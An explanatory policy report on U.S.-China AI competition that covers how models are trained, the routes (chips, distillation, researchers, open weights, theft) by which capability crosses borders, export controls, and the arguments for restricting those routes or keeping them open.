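# U.S.-China AI competition and the routes by which AI capability reaches a rival

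## What makes up AI capability and how it crosses borders

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. American companies make the most capable models. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that Chinese models trail by "several months or more". The two industries are nonetheless closely connected. Chinese companies use American chips, researchers in each country read the other's papers and sometimes take jobs there, and American start-ups build products on Chinese models that are free to download.

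Many American officials worry that AI capability leaks to China through these connections. Other analysts think the United States gains more from them than it loses, or object to calling U.S.-China competition a race. Much of the argument depends on what passes between the two countries and what the receiver can do with it.

AI capability includes what a country's AI systems can do and the country's ability to build better ones. Getting a finished model immediately adds to what its systems can do, but adds much less to its ability to build better ones, which depends on chips, methods and people. A route is any way, lawful or not, for capability to pass from one country to another.

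### Training a language model

The systems at the centre of the rivalry are mostly language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to around 540 gigabytes of text, according to *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, an introduction for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

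The first stage is pre-training. The weights start out as random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless. The developer then runs an enormous amount of text through the model. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. If the text reads "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 2 per cent, the adjustment raises that figure a little. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, because all of these help it predict the next token.

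Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. The model may well answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser). One method, supervised fine-tuning, repeats the prediction exercise on a much smaller collection of good example answers. In another, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes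 its tests. Automatic checks helped produce "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* found that improvement during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models bigger.

Distillation usually belongs to this second stage. A developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher), collects its answers and fine-tunes a weaker model (the student) to imitate them, so people don't have to write the example answers. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, and small students lose much of the teacher's ability. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares DeepSeek-R1,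 a Chinese reasoning model, with its students on a test of graduate-level science questions. R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation can replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error.

### The parts of capability

CSET summarizes modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computing power, algorithms, and data explain how developers make a model, but an account of what crosses borders must also include the weights produced by training, the outputs the finished model gives its users, and the people who know how to do the work.

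Compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, depends on physical chips. A company can buy chips or rent time on someone else's, but it cannot copy a chip as it would a file, and a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time. According to Epoch AI's figures, the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers use most of their compute on experiments to find out which methods work, so a shortage slows research as well as the final training run. Epoch AI judges that copying, hiring and distilling probably do not make up for a tenfold shortfall, but acknowledges that the evidence is thin and that the best models are not always those trained with the most compute.

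Algorithms are the methods used to build and run a model, including the network design, the training procedure and memory-saving techniques. Anyone can read a published algorithm, and outsiders can often reconstruct an unpublished one once they have seen that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

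Written methods leave out much tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to write down. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) gives the example of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. They are difficult to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. A company gets that experience mainly by hiring. Lohn thinks this is changing, because businesses that hand work to AI agents first have to put more of their know-how into digital form, where hackers can reach it.

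Skilled people are worth more than the knowledge they bring, because they can also solve problems nobody has met yet. Like chips, they can be in only one place at a time, so an employer loses a researcher who leaves but still has a file that someone copies.

Data can be copied, bought or made. Much of the raw text for pre-training is on the open web, where developers in both countries can get it. Cleaning it and writing good examples for post-training take a lot of human labour, although developers increasingly have models generate such material instead.

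A model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy has the finished model and can run it or train it further, given enough compute. Some developers keep the file on their own servers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and the *International AI Safety Report* points out that developers cannot recall these weights once they are released. The file does not include the training data or the record of failed experiments, so it helps much more with using this model than with building the next one.

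Customers pay for a closed model's outputs one request at a time, often through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to the model). A single answer reveals very little about the model, but a rival can train its own model on millions of well-chosen answers, which is why American developers object to these distillation campaigns.

### The routes and their legal status

Apart from theft, AI capability crosses borders by four main routes. Each can involve only ordinary trade or professional work, but most can also involve a breach of contract or a crime under American law.

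| Route | What it carries | Lawful | Breach of contract | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid model access | Model outputs | Use within the developer's terms | Training a rival model on the outputs; access from a country the developer bars | Unsettled for distillation |
| Chips and rented compute | Compute | Sale or rental with a licence, or where the rules require none | Resale or sharing that the supplier forbids | Smuggling; wilful supply without a required licence |
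| Researchers who move | Skilled people, tacit knowledge, algorithms | Taking a job abroad | Breaking a confidentiality agreement | Taking trade secrets |
| Publications and open weights | Algorithms, weights, some data | Reading, downloading and running | Breaking an open model's licence | None in ordinary use |

Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether the main American anti-hacking statute, digital copyright law or economic espionage law prohibits distillation that violates a developer's terms. That leaves the developer to enforce its contract by closing the account or suing, and neither does much against a customer abroad who signed up under a false name.

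Whether a chip sale abroad is legal trade or a crime depends on the current export controls, the government rules that forbid or license supply to foreign parties. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. It now considers applications case by case, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). One condition limits shipments of a chip to China to half the volume that American customers have received.

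On rented compute the government went the other way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, covers overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data centre now needs a licence. (The rule has "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, following a presidential order.)

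The same rule removed an export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had created that classification in January 2025 as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

A Chinese developer can use several routes at once while also doing original research. Chan attributes how closely Chinese developers follow American ones to a likely combination of more efficient models, chip smuggling, compute abroad, distillation and other factors. The size of the lag is therefore not enough to determine how much any one route contributed. Capability also flows from China to the United States, because American developers read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open-weight models in detail.

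Cyber-espionage can transfer AI capability without a sale or a change of job. Lohn, who leads a research team at CSET, says China may want to steal model weights, algorithms, tacit knowledge about training, and chips. A thief with the weights would have the original model, whereas distillation gives only an imitation. Lohn thinks models such as Anthropic's Mythos add to the motive for theft. Mythos has strong hacking abilities, and at the time of his testimony Anthropic had shown it only to selected organisations, so outsiders could not pay to try it. His testimony establishes motive and a long record of Chinese hacking, including the theft of intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. It describes no case in which Chinese hackers stole the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time.

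### Timeline

- 2017: China's government issues its New Generation AI Development Plan, which Chan describes as geared towards bringing AI into industry, health care, research and public services.
- October 2022: The U.S. Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- October 2023: The department tightens those controls.
- 15 January 2025: The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and certain model weights. The Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce it.
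- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1.
- 15 January 2026: Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China begins.
- April 2026: Senators introduce the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against distillation that Lohn suspects "might not have the teeth" its title promises.
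- July 2026: The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.
- 25–26 September 2026: Washington and Beijing announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly: the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese government "in November 2026".
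- 19 November 2026: The American rule on rented compute takes effect. On the same day Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen, where disputes over AI chips and export controls stay open, as reported by Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
- 20 November 2026: U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

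## The case for guarding an American lead

Many people in Washington see AI as a new field of great-power rivalry and conclude that the United States should protect its lead by keeping AI capability from reaching China. Members of Congress, think tanks and some AI companies hold versions of this view. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) points out that debates about AI strategy often rest on hidden assumptions. This argument has four, and a reader can accept or reject each one separately.

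1. AI adds decisively to a country's military and economic power. If this is false, AI is one more valuable industry and ordinary trade policy can handle it.
2. A country can turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage. If leads fade whatever the leader does, controls buy only some months of superiority, and they are worth whatever the leader can do in that time.
3. A rival can shorten the gap through routes that are now open. If China's progress is mostly home-grown, closing the routes will not hold it back, and the United States would do better to speed up its own work.
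4. The United States can narrow those routes at acceptable cost. If it cannot, it has to live with the leak and put its effort into defences or into agreements with Beijing.

### How supporters defend each premise

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues for the first premise. It says a government could field a new ability in targeting, hacking or drone coordination "in weeks, not years". Advanced models would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would widen leads elsewhere. The paper's main example is Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

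The Mythos example supports the claim that a lead can provide a dangerous tool some months early, but not that it provides decisive power. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, imagines a system that could find the most efficient way through prepared enemy defences. Even that route, it argues, would be "far from free".

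Supporters base the second premise on a feedback loop. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, which produce better algorithms and models, and those models then help build their successors. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model to find when such a loop would make a lead permanent. The model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can fully replace human labour, and tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, adoption and hardware.

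Gaps tend to shrink as the follower imitates and invests. Two effects work against this: wide use produces experience that improves the technology (with strength β), and better technology spreads into wider use (with strength ρ). When hardware is plentiful, the lead feeds on itself if

βρ > λₓλ_z

Here λₓ and λ_z are the yearly rates at which the quality gap and the usage gap change on their own, and each is negative when its gap shrinks. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, both rates are −0.2 and both strengths are 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. In another, both rates are −0.25 and the strengths are 0.05 and 0.1. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the follower catches up. If λₓ is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement and the quality gap widens on its own.

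Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those extreme runs started with a positive λₓ. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five runs in eight assumed a self-widening gap from the start, and the study describes several of its ranges as speculative.

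Lengthening the initial head start in the simulations from three months to two years made extreme outcomes more common, but the follower still caught up in 20% to 24% of runs. Whether a lead lasted depended on the feedback between the gaps. If the model is right, controls matter most when they slow imitation year after year, and a few extra months at the start won't preserve a lead that would otherwise fade.

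The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party makes the boldest statement of the third premise in an April 2026 report, which concludes that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign chipmaking equipment, foreign high-bandwidth memory, American chips rented through other countries and capabilities taken from American models. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, argues that a cycle of copying explains the steady lag of a few months since early 2025 better than independent innovation does. That inference is weak, because developers who read the same papers and learn from each other's releases could also produce a steady lag. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* call for sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models, concede that the amount of capability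 transferred is "unclear and disputed".

On the fourth premise, Anthropic thinks that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping unauthorised distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Supporters' favourite precedent is the restriction on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The United States persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to keep these machines out of China, and the House Select Committee on the CCP reports that Chinese factories still cannot make the most advanced chips at scale.

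A common objection is that controls push China to build its own industry faster. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without facing comparable controls. This shows that Beijing seeks self-reliance even without controls, though controls could still affect the effort. Controls also carry a risk of retaliation. Feith's testimony mentions that the Trump administration shelved a rule extending restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

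The third and fourth premises are in tension. The more easily capability passes through ordinary web accounts and rented servers, the more valuable and the more difficult it is to stop. The argument holds only if the leaks are large but can still be closed, which is more plausible for bus-sized lithography machines than for text.

### Relative gains, the security dilemma and power transition

Economists usually judge a trade by whether both sides gain. A government that fears its trading partner also asks who gains more, since the partner may turn a larger gain into weapons or leverage. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains, and Kenneth Waltz made it central to his 1979 theory of international politics. Suppose the revenue from a chip sale funds research that adds 2% to American AI capacity, while the chips add 10% to China's. Both countries gain, but the American lead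 shrinks.

The House Select Committee on the CCP applies this reasoning to Nvidia's H200 chips. It adds that each chip shipped to China uses memory and packaging capacity that American buyers are competing for, so the sale may even leave the United States worse off in absolute terms. Feith applies the same reasoning to market share, arguing that selling more chips in China could help Chinese companies train better models and then win customers in other countries. Relative gains justify a restriction only if China gains more than the United States, and people who want to keep channels open dispute that it does.

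The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. When one state arms for its own safety, a rival that cannot be sure of the reason feels less safe and arms too, and both end up with more weapons and no more security. Anthropic presents its proposals as protection for democracies. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes the same proposals as advice to slow down China's AI in place of dialogue. Anthropic does support talks with Chinese experts on AI safety in its paper, though it expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* notes that Beijing has also accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" over possible American investigations of distillation.

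This dilemma gets worse the stronger the first two premises are. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive and permanent advantage has strong reason to act first. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, warns that such a government might consider military action, even nuclear strikes, and might act early because nobody can tell when AI will become decisive. It recommends a shared AI programme under international oversight. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression and give Washington something to bargain with. The disagreement is about how Beijing would respond to falling far behind, which has no precedent in the history of AI.

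According to power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising power catches up with the dominant one, so a wide gap is safer than a narrow one. That fits Anthropic's wish to avoid a "neck-and-neck race", in which it fears both sides would release models without careful testing. But dissatisfaction is also a cause of war in this theory, and shutting a country out of the best technology may increase it.

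### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Supporters often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened exporting advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as TBPN Digest reported in *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). He makes a milder comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he expects AI to reshape policy as thoroughly as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) draws guidance from Henry Kissinger's writing on nuclear strategy and describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among companies and one between the superpowers.

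The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for chips. A handful of companies in the United States and allied countries make the essential equipment, so governments can restrict the supply, much as they restrict bomb-grade uranium. The comparison works less well for almost everything else. Unlike a bomb, the same chips and models serve hospitals, factories and armies, so a ban gives up far more ordinary trade. A finished model is a file that can be copied in hours. There may be no signal as clear as a nuclear test when AI becomes militarily decisive. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and strategists have not agreed on an equivalent for AI.

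Nuclear history also raises doubts about the second premise. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949 but did not turn it into lasting control over the Soviet Union. Supporters can reply that AI already helps to build better AI, whereas atomic bombs did not help to design better bombs. The precedent is therefore weak evidence either way, and the argument still depends mainly on this feedback loop.

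Wildeford and Bearman draw a different lesson from the Cold War. American policymakers once planned badly because they believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet advantage in long-range missiles that did not exist. Wildeford and Bearman fear a similar mistake now, because distillation makes Chinese developers look more capable on their own than they are.

### Military, economic and political stakes

People who agree that the lead matters often disagree about why. The military argument concerns who could win a war or break into the other side's networks. Feith cites Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the 12-day war in 2025, and Ukraine's attacks on strategic aircraft with drones launched deep inside Russia. These examples show what precise intelligence and cheap autonomous weapons can do, but not that having a better language model a few months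 sooner decided the outcome. Supporters also point to the Chinese armed forces' purchases of tools built on DeepSeek's models.

The economic argument is about who earns the return on AI. According to Wildeford and Bearman, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion since 2024 on compute for research and development, which they must recover from customers. A company that copies their models can charge less or give its own model away. This is a good argument for punishing the copying but a weaker one for banning chip sales, because those sales earn American companies money. The exception would be if the chips cost other American companies more in lost business than the sales bring in.

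People who make the political version of the argument consider a Chinese lead more dangerous than an American one because of the kind of government that would control the technology. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic argues that AI could remove that need. Feith fears that Beijing would build AI systems for this purpose and then export them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says in its announcement of Bill Drexel's report *Promethean Rivalry* that the stakes also include norms of conflict, bioethics and catastrophic risks.

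The case also depends heavily on the second premise. China's government already runs extensive surveillance with existing tools, as Anthropic's own account of Xinjiang describes. In the better of the company's two scenarios, China still reaches America's 2028 level in 2029 or 2030, so the benefit would have to come from what democracies do in that year or two, chiefly writing rules that others then follow. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

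### Who makes the case and what they stand to gain

The case for guarding an American lead in AI predates ChatGPT. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. The commission called AI a "constellation of technologies" that build on one another, a description that the House Select Committee on the CCP now uses to explain why chipmaking machines, chips and models all need protection. Some of the same people took the idea into government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a *Wired* report that traced the October 2022 export controls to a few officials with links to CSET, the Georgetown research centre. They included Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, and Tarun Chhabra.

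Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the argument most dramatically in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He then started an investment fund focused on AI. Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage.

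Today's supporters differ most over how much to restrict. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to impose countrywide bans on key chipmaking tools, require licences for rented compute and treat unauthorised distillation as industrial espionage. It admits that it uses "steal" broadly, to include conduct the law does not clearly forbid. Feith prioritises compute, calling it China's "principal chokepoint". Both wrote before the November rule on overseas data centres, which addresses one of the gaps they complained about. Mahmood goes further than either, describing a coordinated Chinese campaign of theft that may soon extend to sabotage, and identifying foreign staff at American AI companies as a major danger.

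*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, treats large-scale distillation as a threat to the American lead, but acknowledges real Chinese engineering and warns that "convergence does not establish causation". Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, takes the narrowest position. He considers a ban on distillation unenforceable because every AI developer distils models and anyone who can read a model's answers can train on them. He would sanction Chinese companies for the fraud they use to get access, and expects this to "slow, not stop," Chinese progress.

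Everyone making these claims has something at stake. Congress created the select committee to examine competition with China, so finding little danger would weaken the committee's reason to exist. Feith, a Hudson Institute fellow and former Trump administration official, is defending a policy that began in Trump's first term. Mahmood's employer, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the president. Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google and invests in technology companies, chaired the 2021 commission and then founded SCSP to continue its work. Fedasiuk has advised the State Department on China, and analysts in his field gain influence when Washington takes the rivalry seriously.

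Anthropic has the most direct commercial interest. It sells models that compete with much cheaper Chinese ones, and it wants Congress to make unauthorised distillation clearly illegal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that the company was winning the market and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. It also works for the government. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that the company had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic has also given up some business. Chhabra (2025), by then testifying for the company, told the Senate that it refuses to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chipmakers have the opposite interest. Nvidia earns money when Chinese companies buy its chips, and Fedasiuk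 quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price.

Anthropic's position changed in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also called for developers to slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. He repeated that not building AI at all would place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A wide lead would make such a slowdown easier because American developers could spend months on safety and still be ahead, whereas with a narrow lead each month of caution might let China overtake them.

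## The case for keeping channels open

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China still oppose broad restrictions. They reject the fourth premise, that Washington can narrow the routes without giving up too much. People, money and ideas move in both directions along each route, and these critics think America has received more than it has given. If they are right, closing a route could shrink the lead Washington wants to protect.

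The argument depends on America's place at the centre of an international network, in which its universities and companies deal with researchers and customers from almost everywhere and can combine what each country has to offer. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy over military force, says in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* that this position brought the United States the world's most talented students and scientists and let it set the norms of research. A country in that position also has more to lose from a reputation for shutting people out, since a rule against one nationality can deter talented people from others.

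### The break-even condition

Suppose a restriction lowers American capability by *a* and Chinese capability by *c*, measured on the same scale. The gap between the two countries changes by *c* − *a*, so it widens only if China loses more than the United States does. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States scores 100 and China 60. A restriction that lowers the American score by 3 points and the Chinese score by 2 cuts the gap from 40 to 39. But the ratio of the American score to the Chinese one rises slightly, from 1.667 to 1.672, because 2 points are a bigger share of 60 than 3 are of 100. Whether the restriction increased the American lead therefore depends on whether the lead is measured as a difference or a ratio.

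A government that also cares about prosperity at home can justify a restriction only if the security it gains from China's loss outweighs everything its own people lose from the restriction.

The case for a chip ban also depends on timing. Suppose a ban sets China back 10 points a year for three years, until Chinese factories make a replacement, and sets American companies back 2 points a year permanently. China's total loss stops at 30 points, and the American total passes it after 15 years. If the Chinese replacement starts winning customers in other countries, this happens sooner. If AI becomes decisive within the first three years, the later losses hardly matter and the ban looks much better.

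Nobody can settle the dispute by arithmetic, because there is no common scale for comparing a doctoral student, a chip and a lost sale. The condition still helps identify arguments that include only one country's losses.

### Foreign researchers and the "capture effect"

Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a Quincy Institute brief, applies the net-flow argument to people. He argues that the two countries' systems are competing, and that the number of scientists a country educates matters less than what its universities, companies and investors can do with them. He describes a "capture effect" in which the American system attracts strong foreign students, puts them to work in its laboratories, keeps many of them through their most productive years and turns their research into products and companies. Of the Chinese citizens who earned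 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2017–19, 83% were still in the country in 2023. Those who go home leave behind papers and patents that belong to American institutions.

University laboratories also depend on Chinese students. By Simon's estimate, they make up about 30% of graduate enrolment in engineering and computer science and spend $12–15 billion a year on tuition and living costs. Universities collect much of that money, so they have a financial interest in this argument. If the United States shut these students out, it would have to pay other people to do their work, and Simon finds little evidence that it is preparing to do so.

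He proposes "smart openness", which would keep teaching and fundamental research open by default and add extra safeguards in a few clearly defined areas, such as advanced chip manufacturing and military uses of AI. Officials would assess the risk of each project and not exclude people by nationality alone. The federal government would also pay for universities' security staff, because universities that have to enforce vague rules with their own money tend to block harmless work too.

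The Quincy Institute brief's main example of overreach is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. The brief cites a *MIT Technology Review* count of at least 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. After 2018, departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75%, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The prosecutions may have caused that rise, and so sent China some of the expertise that prosecutors wanted to keep at home. The timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it, because China was also recruiting harder.

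In an appendix, Simon lists 15 ways in which the United States has gained from educational exchange and concludes that it "consistently benefited more than China". The obvious weakness is that there is no matching list of Chinese gains. The American gains are also slightly overstated. A table of benefits from Chinese students includes the 26% of start-up founders who were born abroad, but that figure covers founders from every foreign country.

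Another problem is that Simon's averages mostly cover all of science and engineering, while a few people who know how to train a frontier model might take more AI capability to China than thousands of ordinary graduates. Simon could answer that such work belongs on the sensitive list. But because civilians and armies use the same models, a category like "military-relevant AI" would be hard to keep narrow.

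The Quincy Institute has better evidence that one kind of separation did China little harm. Papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, while China's share of the world's most-cited research kept growing. It concludes that the United States lost its early view of Chinese work without slowing that work. In the terms used above, *c* was small and *a* was not zero. However, Chinese scientists could still read American papers, so the decline is weak evidence of what a tighter restriction would do. Publication counts are also a poor measure of who can build the best models.

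### Chip sales and dependence

Nvidia makes a similar argument about trade. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on 1 December that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Chinese developers write programs for Nvidia's chips and software, and they would have to rewrite and retest that code to switch suppliers. They have little reason to do that while they can buy good American chips. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, then loses sales and customer feedback that would help it improve, while Nvidia earns money it can spend on research.

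Some Trump administration officials have made this case more bluntly. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weaker chip than the H200. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wanted the H20 to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He told The Daily Wire that the way to win a technology race is to have the most developers and apps on your platform, though he opposed selling China the newest chips.

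The argument also has supporters outside government and Nvidia. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks controls give Chinese companies "an imperative" to develop substitutes. In the institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*, he warns that those substitutes could become standard both in China and in the countries that buy its technology. The American loss would then extend well beyond the Chinese market.

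Nvidia has the most money at stake. Huang complained in 2025 that a $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed" to American companies. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The U.S. government also earns money. It required a 15% share of the revenue as a condition of H20 sales, and it charges a 25% tariff on H200s that enter the United States on their way to China. *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that found a dozen Trump family ties to Nvidia.

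At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The dependence argument could be sound whatever Huang's motives are, and Beijing's behaviour is a better test of it.

So far, China's response to chip sales counts against lasting dependence. Senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting, and Beijing told technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to OODA Loop, citing the *Financial Times*. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (September 2025) predicted that sales were unlikely to create a lasting reliance on American technology. In 2026 Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers of the H200, but Beijing restricted imports. The Express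 Tribune reported that by November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why.

Beijing's limits on American chips lend Huang some support, since China would have less reason to keep the chips out if they were not taking business from Huawei. Exports may well hurt Huawei, then, but Beijing can block them or let in just enough chips to relieve the worst shortages. The limits also make it harder to blame American controls for China's drive towards self-sufficiency. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller argues that Washington is "building the very rival it fears", yet he also describes a $47 billion Chinese fund for domestic chipmaking and official pressure on companies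 not to buy from Nvidia.

Even real dependence might be hard to exploit. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode on the H20 decision, raises the questions of how dependent China would let itself become and whether Washington could use that dependence later. Washington has leverage only if it might one day cut off supply, and that possibility gives Beijing a reason to prepare. The host, Jordan Schneider, mentions a benefit that doesn't require threatening a cutoff, which is that the risk of a conflict over Taiwan may be lower if China relies on chips made there.

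Opponents of chip sales also judge them by relative gains. Slotkin (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote to Lutnick that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the two countries' armed forces. Sales to China may also add little money for research if American buyers would have bought the same chips.

Some of the same reasoning applies to paid access to models. A Chinese company that builds a product on an American model pays the developer and would have to redo work if it switched to another model. But it can also use the model's outputs to train a replacement, whereas using a chip doesn't help anyone make another one.

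### Leaks that may be worth tolerating

Despite that difference, not everyone thinks unauthorised distillation is worth a major campaign to stop. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, concluded after visits to most of China's leading AI developers that some of them distil American models mainly because they lack good training data. China has no developed industry of companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and check such data. If American developers blocked distillation, demand would create that industry, and the newsletter predicts only "a temporary setback". Letting some distillation continue might even keep a competitor behind, since a model that only imitates another cannot overtake it.

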